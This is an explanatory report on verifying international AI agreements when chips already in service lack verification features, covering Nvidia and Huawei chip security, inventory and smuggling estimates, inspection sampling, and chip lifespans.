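# Verifying AI agreements when chips already in use lack verification features

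## What existing chips lack

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a leading model takes a great many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example. Proposals for an international agreement on AI rely largely on controlling chips because, unlike code or data, chips are countable physical objects, and a handful of companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. A recurring idea is to build chips that give a foreign inspector reliable evidence of where they are and what they have computed.

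A rule that requires verification features in new chips does nothing about the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. A compliant chip is one made with the features an agreement requires, and a legacy chip is one made without them. When such an agreement takes effect, practically every chip in service will be a legacy chip.

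The same difficulty already arises in national legislation such as the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling that may be included in this year's defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the government a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" abroad. Read literally, that leaves out a chip that reached a foreign data centre in 2024 and has stayed with the same owner since.

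### Firmware, keys and attestation

AI chips are installed in servers, often eight to a server, and fast links connect the servers into a cluster that can work on a single model. Each chip has firmware, the low-level software that starts it and controls its hardware. Anyone who controls the firmware can determine much of what the chip can do and report, so manufacturers protect it with digital signatures.

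A digital signature rests on a pair of numbers. The private key stays secret and produces the signature, while the public key, which anyone may have, checks it. If a chip holds a private key that nobody can copy out of it, a message with a valid signature must have come from that chip. Attestation puts this to use: it is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or its state. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from Nvidia, describes how it works on the H100. Simplified, the steps are:

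1. The party that wants assurance sends the chip a fresh random number, so that a recording of an earlier answer will not pass.
2. The chip measures its firmware and configuration, and signs the measurements together with the random number.
3. A chain of certificates links that signature to a key that Nvidia burned into the chip's fuses at the factory, and from there to Nvidia's own root certificate.
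4. A verification service, normally Nvidia's, compares the measurements with reference values for that chip model and driver version, and returns a pass or a fail.

Passing the check shows only that a genuine Nvidia chip held approved firmware at the time. It doesn't show how many other chips were working alongside that chip, or what it was doing a month earlier.

### Three things to verify

The inspecting party is the state or body that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or company whose chips it checks. O'Gara and colleagues discuss three things an inspecting party would want to check: a chip's location, the cluster it belongs to, and the work it has done, such as training. Each check requires the chip to have a different capability.

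Location is the easiest property to verify. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means a distance of at most 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant but cannot make it look closer, and using several servers in different places narrows down its location. The chip needs a private key that cannot leave it, since otherwise a small device near the server could sign replies in its place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the software version of this method as achievable in the near term. He cites an estimate that it would require several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

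The US chip industry's trade association has publicly called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking.

Cluster membership matters because a rule might permit small jobs and restrict large ones. Chips in a big training run constantly exchange data over fast links. If all traffic on those links were encrypted, and each chip had to identify its partner before they could exchange readable data, a signed list of partners would show the cluster's size and shape. This would require encryption and authentication on the links between chips across the whole cluster.

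Finding out what software a chip ran is much harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the chip needs secure boot, meaning that it will start only with approved system software. That software could then log the chip's work and sign the log with a private key that the owner can neither read nor overwrite. Secure boot must also be at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it, physically or digitally, without leaving lasting signs. The paper counts even switching off an optional secure boot as tampering. The log must also be complete, because an accurate record of some of the chip's work is of little use if the owner can leave out the rest.

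### What current chips have

All of these features are at least partly present in chips now in use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that much of the required functionality was already widespread on commercial chips, including leading AI chips. Existing chips therefore lack verification features to varying degrees, and the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, shows how much of the functionality a chip already in use can have.

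The H100's root of trust, on which all the other checks depend, is the key in its fuses. According to Nertney's paper, Nvidia destroys every other copy of that key during manufacture. The chip also has attestation, described above, and secure boot, which allows it to run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. In its confidential computing mode, the chip and a suitable central processor shield a customer's code and data from the machine's operator while the work is running.

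Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic on the chip's links. In principle, this coarse record of the chip's work is close to what an inspecting party would want for measuring a training run. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to them. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that full confidential mode, which offers the strongest protection, switches the counters off because a snooper could use them to infer a customer's activity.

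The H100's biggest shortcoming is in the links between chips. On Hopper, the H100's generation, confidential computing can cover all eight GPUs in a server, but the traffic between them stays unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic, again for up to eight GPUs. (Ansari, writing in April 2026, describes GPU confidential computing as unable to handle several chips at once, but Nvidia's August 2025 paper is the better source on this point.) A run on 100,000 chips would be split into 12,500 groups of eight, and nothing in this design certifies that the groups belong to the same job.

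The A100, from the Ampere generation before Hopper, has considerably fewer security features than Hopper chips. Nertney describes how Nvidia added these features over several generations. The V100 authenticated its firmware, and the T4 also encrypted it so that attackers could not easily study it. Ampere added a separate microcontroller outside the GPU, which checks whether the firmware is still valid or Nvidia has revoked it. Nvidia did not add confidential computing until Hopper. An A100 can therefore refuse bad firmware, which is useful to its owner, but it gives an inspector little to use for verification.

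It is harder to tell whether Huawei's Ascend chips have verification features. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, along with Nvidia, Google and Graphcore, among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing, but they do not specify which chip models. Even Nvidia's system, which is better documented, was hard for outsiders to understand. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered information and experiments, and filled some gaps with reasoned speculation. A planner would be wise to treat an Ascend as lacking verification features until Huawei or an independent laboratory demonstrates otherwise.

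Nvidia also provides software with every chip it sells, and one recent product, Fleet Intelligence, is directly relevant to verification. It is a free monitoring service in which the customer installs a small program on its servers that reports on the GPUs to Nvidia. When Nvidia announced the service's general release, it listed Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin as supported, but offered attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. So although the H100, a Hopper chip, can attest to a customer who sets up confidential computing, Fleet Intelligence does not use that capability.

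| Chip family | Firmware protection | Confidential computing | Encrypted links between chips | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | Authenticated firmware | No | No | Not supported |
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | Adds an external check and revocation | No | No | Not supported |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | Secure boot with a key in the chip's fuses | Yes, up to 8 chips | No | Monitoring only |
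| Nvidia Blackwell | Secure boot with a key in the chip's fuses | Yes, up to 8 chips | Yes, up to 8 chips | Monitoring and attestation |
| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Implemented or announced | Unclear | Not applicable |

### Whom the features protect

Nvidia designed the features in the table for customers whose concerns differ from those of someone verifying an AI agreement. Blackwell is therefore further from compliance than the table suggests, and so is the H100, which appears slightly behind it.

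A hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company to analyse patient records may fear that the company, or another tenant on the same machines, will read the data. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it aims to keep the host from reading or altering the customer's code and data, and to block basic physical attacks such as a probe on the cable between processor and GPU. When an AI lab rents dedicated machines, Nvidia's documentation treats the infrastructure's owner as untrusted and the lab's own software and administrators as trusted.

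Verification between states reverses this, because the party under suspicion is the tenant, whose software and administrators the design trusts. The tenant will often own the building as well. It has no reason to fear its own host, and if it is cheating, it has a strong incentive to help the host deceive the inspecting party.

Nvidia's papers place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable when the attacker is a rogue technician at a reputable cloud company. It is not reasonable when the attacker is a government with its own laboratories, permanent possession of the chips and years to work on them. Past attacks give little confidence that chip security would stop even weaker opponents. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

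The security features of existing chips are also not designed to prevent denial of service. If a cloud company unplugs a GPU, a customer such as a hospital loses an afternoon's work and can complain. But if a chip covered by an AI agreement stops responding in a foreign data centre, the inspecting party has to decide whether the cause is a hardware fault or a violation.

On the H100, the hypervisor (the software the machine's operator uses to divide it among users) can turn confidential computing on or off for each GPU. When it is off, none of the special encryption and authentication paths are active. This is harmless for customers, because those who want protection will check that it is on before sending any data, but an inspector needs to know about the periods when nobody was checking.

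Another problem is that the chain of trust ends at Nvidia, which issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the usual verification service. Nertney mentions a local alternative for isolated sites, at the risk of using outdated data about revoked certificates, but the reference values and root certificate still come from Nvidia. A Chinese inspecting party would have to trust what an American company says about American chips, and an American party inspecting Ascends would face the same problem in reverse. Baker and colleagues count untrusted designers and manufacturers among the inherent obstacles to on-chip verification. They suggest that disclosing designs extensively and physically checking that the chips match them might eventually help.

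The confidential computing features on existing chips can be very useful for agreements because they can let one party test another's AI model without the tester seeing the model or the owner seeing the test. Baker and colleagues point to a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on confidential safety evaluations. This works when both sides want the test to happen. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the features on an H100 or Blackwell chip seem adequate for the first. CNAS also says that tamper evidence, which is less demanding than making tampering impossible, may be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time.

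Fleet Intelligence is probably the nearest thing to chip verification in wide use, though it is a mild form. Nvidia launched it as an opt-in service. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer firms that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use it as a check on smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges location from server data and communication delays. That is about half of one per cent of 20.2 million chips. The monitoring program runs on the customer's own servers. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia told reporters its GPUs contain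 no kill switch and that data flows only from customer to company. That will reassure customers, but it also means an agreement could not count on Nvidia to shut down a chip that turns up in the wrong place.

### The possible responses

An agreement that has to live with legacy chips has six options, and it can combine them.

- Manufacturers can update the firmware, so that features already in the silicon serve an inspecting party as well as a customer.
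- The parties can retrofit, which means adding hardware such as network taps or power sensors around chips that are already installed.
- Owners can consolidate their legacy chips at declared sites, data centres that the inspected party has reported and opened to monitoring.
- Owners can retire the chips, under observation, by destroying or permanently disabling them.
- Everyone can wait for compliant chips to outnumber the old ones.
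- The parties can accept a residual gap, an amount of computing capacity that stays unverified after they have done everything else.

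## Counting and sorting the chips already in use

Choosing among these six options requires an inventory of the chips in use. A firmware update that works for 50,000 H100s in a large cloud company's data center does nothing about a few hundred A100s in a university basement that no inspector knows about. The best public starting point is Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, which draw on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage.

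### How many chips there are

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count can mislead. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. These rates come from specification sheets, and Epoch calls the measure an imperfect proxy for real performance.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million, but that is a count of chips rather than H100-equivalents, so the similarity means little.) If a chip takes one quarter to get from delivery into use, about 16 million of the 20 million were running on that date, or about 12 million if it takes two. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, with server assemblers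 or in unfinished halls, and an inspection that visited only working data centres would miss them.

The stock of AI chips grew from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to an estimated 42 million by the end of September 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would have added about 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026. Google's shipments fit the trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives 2 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2026, up from just under 1 million in the last quarter of 2025. But Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so growth is uneven and the estimated total could easily be several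 million out. Most figures for ownership and smuggling stop at the end of 2025, so they should be compared with the 20 million total.

The next table divides those 20 million by maker and generation. The Blackwell row is a rough calculation: 2.5 to 3 million chips sold by October 2025, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, plus two months of further sales.

| Chips | Sold by the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents |
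|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 8 to 9.5 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200, without the versions for China) | 4 to 4.3 |
| Google TPUs owned by Google | almost 4 (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5) |
| Everything else: Amazon, AMD, Huawei, A100s, Nvidia's chips for China | 2 to 4 |

Blackwell's lead has grown since then, because Nvidia had booked no sales of Blackwell's successor, Rubin, by July 2026. If Nvidia kept its share of about two-thirds of new capacity, Blackwell now makes up more than half of the world's stock and Hopper about a tenth. This helps an inspecting party, since Blackwell has better security features than Hopper.

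The A100 offers little that an inspector can use, but it accounts for only a small share of computing capacity. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing in its fiscal year to January 2023, when the A100 was its main product. At $10,000 to $15,000 a chip, that revenue would cover at most 1.1 million A100s. Each has about a third of the capacity of an H100, so together they equal less than 0.4 million H100s. Even if that figure is doubled to allow for other years, A100s make up less than 4% of the 2025 total.

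### How far the estimate could be off

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch estimates Nvidia's chip sales by taking the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter, splitting it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and dividing by an estimated price. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom, which handles TPU production, and divides by production cost plus a margin. It takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts. Epoch is least sure of its estimates for Amazon, where its central figures depend on indirect evidence.

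Most of Epoch's 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Even the figures for Nvidia, the best-documented maker, are quite uncertain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that it had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimates from the accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. That means 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000, so a $5,000 difference in the assumed price changes the count by 800,000 chips.

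The model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Huang's figure works out to 3 million. The difference is about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Bookkeeping errors can be about as large. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the total, from its ownership figures after finding that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from a residual category.

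These estimates are good enough for following an industry, but not for establishing whether a country is hiding 100,000 chips. To establish that, an inspecting party would need the manufacturers' shipping records for each chip.

### Who owns them, and where they are

Ownership is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All five are listed American companies with auditors and asset registers, so their declarations could cover about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents.

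The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so it shows OpenAI owning very little, although OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Tenants can also change quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An inventory should list chips by owner, because owners have the purchase records and change less often, and include the tenant as a detail that needs regular updating.

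AI computing capacity is also concentrated geographically. Epoch analyzed customs records and found that 72% of the capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count that covered only large clusters, put about 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

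Other figures for China differ from these because they measure different things. Epoch puts Chinese companies' share of ownership at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which would be 13 or 14% of the stock at the end of 2025, but that includes Western cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. An agreement has to specify which measure it uses. The inventory should record both where chips are located, so that inspectors know where they need access, and who owns them, because the owner has to make the declaration.

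### What the books leave unaccounted for

The basic check on any set of declarations is a subtraction:

*unaccounted for = produced − declared − verifiably retired*

Inspectors should do this separately for each chip model, and by serial number if they can. A chip scrapped without witnesses stays in the remainder, because inspectors can't distinguish it from a hidden one.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under scrutiny for its ties to China, is a small example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. No retirements have been proven, so about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports, are unaccounted for. That doesn't prove smuggling, since the catalogue may be incomplete, and Epoch treats the number that reached China as uncertain.

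The subtraction is much less informative for the whole world, because it takes one very large number from another. Suppose production was 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take 2 million, and owners declare 18.5 million and prove that they retired 0.5 million. The remainder is 1 million, give or take 2 million, so anywhere from none to 3 million could be missing.

Researchers have studied smuggling more than any other part of the remainder. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It is smaller than the disagreement over Blackwell sales described above, so revenue-based estimates could not have revealed smuggling on this scale.

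Epoch estimated its figure in two ways. The first method starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, discounts that number for doubtful claims, and scales it up for undetected cases. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Some of the same cases inform both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

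Other estimates are in the same range. CNAS (2025) published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and a later ChinaTalk estimate that built on that work came to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Trade records capture only part of this. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Official statistics can also conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

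Resale makes chips harder to trace. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and one dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. After two or three such sales, the manufacturer's record of the first buyer is little help in locating a chip. The last buyer also has a reason not to declare a smuggled chip, since the buyer could lose the chip and expose the supplier. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a set date, which the US government might find hard to accept.

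China would also worry that the American declaration was incomplete. If 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States, a 5% error in its declaration would be 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling into China. Careless mistakes by a country with that many chips could leave as much computing power undeclared as deliberate evasion elsewhere.

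### Checking declared chips by sampling

Inspectors can't look at every chip on a list of millions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that they inspect a random sample large enough that they would be likely to detect a violation. Under his proposal, inspectors would read logs from the sampled chips, but the same method also works for confirming that the chips are there.

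Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* independent checks all find their chip is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With 1% missing and a 90% chance of detection, this is ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), or about 230 checks.

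| Share of declared chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For a large stock, the number of checks needed to detect a given share of missing chips doesn't depend on the size of the stock. This can give false comfort, because a small share of a large stock can still be many chips. One per cent of 10 million chips is 100,000, about as many as a leading training run uses. Inspectors who want to detect 10,000 missing chips among 10 million have to look for a 0.1% shortfall, which takes about 2,300 checks.

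The formula also assumes that inspectors draw individual chips at random from the whole list. Inspectors should therefore draw the chips first and then travel at short notice to wherever those chips are, so that the owner can't move chips in from elsewhere. Picking 20 data centres out of 200 and checking a dozen chips at each would be cheaper, but if all the missing chips belong to a single site, inspectors would have only a 10% chance of visiting it. Remote location checks could replace some visits for chips that support them.

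A missing chip will often have an innocent explanation, such as a return to the manufacturer for repair. If honest mistakes affect 0.5% of entries, inspectors who check 230 entries will find at least one mistake about 68% of the time. They therefore need a procedure for checking discrepancies against repair receipts and replacement serial numbers before anybody alleges a violation.

Checking that declared chips are at their listed locations cannot reveal chips that the owner never declared. If a state has a million chips but declares only 900,000, every check will succeed as long as those 900,000 are where they are listed.

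Inspectors can include undeclared chips in their sample by picking serial numbers from the manufacturer's shipping records rather than from the inspected party's declaration. They then ask the inspected party to produce those chips or prove they were retired. This works best when the manufacturer is outside the inspected party's control, as Nvidia is for China. It works badly for Huawei's chips in China, or for Nvidia's in the United States, unless the inspecting party is first satisfied that the shipping records are complete.

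*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more weight on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. Chips come through a narrow supply chain, whereas hidden sites may be hard to detect and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

### Reconstructing past production

Nuclear inspectors have already had to check whether a first declaration was complete. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its stock of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to decide whether anything was missing. President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly admit to the weapons programme until March 1993.

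The agency's inspectors reviewed years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium. They compared the natural uranium that went in with the enriched uranium and waste that came out, to see whether the plant could have made more than South Africa declared. At first the figures did not balance. South Africa provided further records and gave the inspectors wide access to sites and former staff, and in September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete. This did not prove that nothing was missing, but other governments accepted it.

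Inspectors could reconstruct chip production much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The chips a manufacturer finished, plus the faulty ones it scrapped, should match the wafers it ordered from the foundry and the memory it bought. If a company reports 3 million finished chips but bought enough memory for 3.3 million, it has to explain the difference. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, since each can be identified individually and none is left behind as residue in pipes.

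The comparison with South Africa is less encouraging about what happens after production. South Africa's enriched uranium came from its own plants and stayed with a government that had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. AI chips have passed through thousands of private buyers in many countries, some of whom broke the law to get them. Shavit warned, when the total was still in the hundreds of thousands, that governments might be unable to locate some of the older chips. A reconstruction could establish fairly well how many chips exist, but it would reveal much less about where the undeclared ones went. Realistically, it would put an upper limit on how many are missing.

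### A rule for sorting the chips

After the inventory, four properties determine how to treat each chip. Location matters most because it determines whether inspectors can get access. Cluster size affects whether it is worth installing equipment on site, and the chip's security features determine how much of the verification can be done through firmware. The owner matters because a cloud company with its own engineers can update 100,000 chips in a way that a small firm with 50 can't.

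Any exemption for small clusters should be based on the total number of chips an owner controls, including through subsidiaries. Scher and Thiergart point out that several groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Exempting each small site separately would give owners a reason to split their clusters.

In the table below, a chip gets the treatment in the first row that describes it.

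| Group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| On a manufacturer's records, but neither declared nor verifiably retired | Trace it; count it in the residual gap until someone produces it |
| In a country outside the agreement, or at a site closed to inspectors | Move it to a declared site; otherwise count it in the residual gap |
| Few or undocumented security features, small owner | Move it to a declared site or retire it |
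| Few or undocumented security features, large owner | Add monitoring hardware around the cluster |
| Hopper or Blackwell, small owner | Update the firmware if the owner can manage it; otherwise move the chip |
| Hopper or Blackwell, large owner | Update the firmware, and add hardware where links between chips are unprotected |

Most of the world's capacity falls into the last row, and a few American companies hold most of it. The Ascends in China's large data centres belong in the fourth row. Google's TPUs also belong there until Google shows an inspecting party what their security features can do. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites would start in the first row. If they turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, they would move to whichever row fitted their new owner.

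## How long chips stay in service

That sorting rule takes the stock as it stands on one day. Chips also age, and a planner might hope that enough legacy chips will soon drop out by themselves to make the more expensive treatments unnecessary. Whether they will depends on what counts as dropping out, because a chip's life can end in at least four senses:

- It breaks, and nobody can repair it.
- Developers stop using its design for frontier training, meaning the largest training runs of the day.
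- Its accounting life runs out, so its owner's books no longer give it any value.
- Running it costs more than it earns.

A chip's use in frontier training, its accounting life and its profitable life can end many years apart. For example, an H100 bought in 2023 may leave frontier training around the end of 2026 and be fully depreciated in 2029, yet still earn money in the 2030s.

### Physical failure

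The best-known failure figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its language model Llama 3. Meta used 16,384 H100s, and in 54 days the job suffered 419 unplanned interruptions. Lockwood, who reproduces Meta's breakdown in his notes on hardware reliability, lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. Scaled up to a year, that is

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

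or about nine faults a year for every 100 chips. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, treated this as a failure rate and projected that about 27% of the chips would fail within three years. The figure is still in circulation: McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives 9% as the share of modern data-centre GPUs that fail each year.

But Meta counted interruptions rather than permanent chip failures. When an H100 hits an uncorrectable memory error, it normally stops the affected program, marks the bad row of memory, and swaps in a spare row at the next reset. The job crashes, but the chip can be used again. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering crashed training jobs, cites production data from ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training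 processes resolved 73% of failures. Many of the remaining failures need only a reset or a repair.

The best recent data on how often chips leave service come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) report in *Story of Two GPUs* that its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. Over the same periods, the chips had 16,642 critical errors, roughly 2,800 for each replacement.

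Six replacements are too few to give a precise replacement rate. With only two H100s lost, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. A commercial cluster would probably lose more, because Delta's chips were in use only 41 to 51% of the time on average and staff had already removed defective hardware during initial testing, before the count began. Still, heavy use doesn't seem to ruin chips quickly. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% of them ever recorded an uncorrectable "double-bit" memory error.

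If a fraction *a* of chips fails for good each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *a*)ᵗ.

| Permanent losses per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 7 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Delta's A100s) | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 0.8% (Delta's H100s) | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 3% (upper end for Delta's H100s) | 86% | 81% | 74% |
| 9% (Meta's interruptions, misread as losses) | 62% | 52% | 39% |

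An agreement can't rely on breakage to remove legacy chips. Even if the 9% were a true annual loss rate, half the chips would still work after about 7.3 years (ln(0.5)/ln(0.91)). Of the world's roughly 4 million Hopper chips, 2.5 million would still work after five years at that rate, and more than 3.8 million at Delta's rate.

The table assumes a constant failure rate, but one large fleet failed much more often as it aged. Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, ran for nearly seven years from 2012. Failures became so frequent that the laboratory began replacing GPUs before they failed, and it had replaced about 8,500 by early 2017, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. It couldn't replace them all because Nvidia had stopped making the part. Not all of those 8,500 had broken. *SSH-Net*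 (2026), which reanalyses Titan's records, finds that 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had a failure of one of the two main types.

The H100 may have its own weakness, in memory repair. Cui and colleagues point out that the version in Delta has 2.4 times the A100's memory but the same 512 spare rows for repairs. Delta's H100s had eight failed repairs in five months, while its A100s had none in two and a half years. Nobody has run H100s long enough to know how this would affect them at seven years old.

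Inspectors can also use failure rates to check an owner's claims that missing chips have broken. Suppose a state declares a million chips and reports each year that 9%, or 90,000, have broken and been scrapped. If the true loss rate were 1%, only 10,000 would have broken, and the other 80,000 would be nearly enough for a leading training run. Inspectors would again have to allow for repairs and replacements, and there could be a great many. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failures at 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which needed the vendor's help.

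### The end of frontier training

Epoch AI has measured how long commercial chip designs stay in use for frontier training, from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. Among the five designs released since Nvidia's V100 that are apparently no longer used to train frontier models, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5. For seven older designs, the median is 2.6 years.

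Epoch considers a chip design finished if at least seven months have passed since its last frontier model. Among chips since the V100, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were shorter than seven months. The A100 and Google's TPU v4 both count as finished under this rule.

The median is the lifespan of the middle design out of five, so a single new case could shift it by months. The method also leaves out designs still in use, which may turn out to last the longest. Epoch couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 frontier models and thinks that nine of those might affect the results. However, developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lifespans slightly too long. The data support an estimate no more precise than about four years, give or take one.

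On that basis the H100, on sale since late 2022, should be leaving frontier training about now, and Blackwell should follow around the end of 2028. The period runs from Nvidia's release of a design, not from a customer's purchase of a chip, so an H100 delivered in late 2024 would have had only about two years of frontier use left.

Leaving the frontier doesn't mean that a chip stops training models that matter. Epoch also looked at its broader list of notable models. There, the longest interval between a chip's release and its last use was 6.5 years. (The median was lower, at 2.1 years, because the broader list brings in unpopular chips that developers soon dropped.)

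### The depreciation dispute

Investors have also been arguing about chip lifespans, because the assumed lifespan affects reported profits. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, which accountants call depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if spread over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life makes profits look better, although the company has spent the same amount on the chip.

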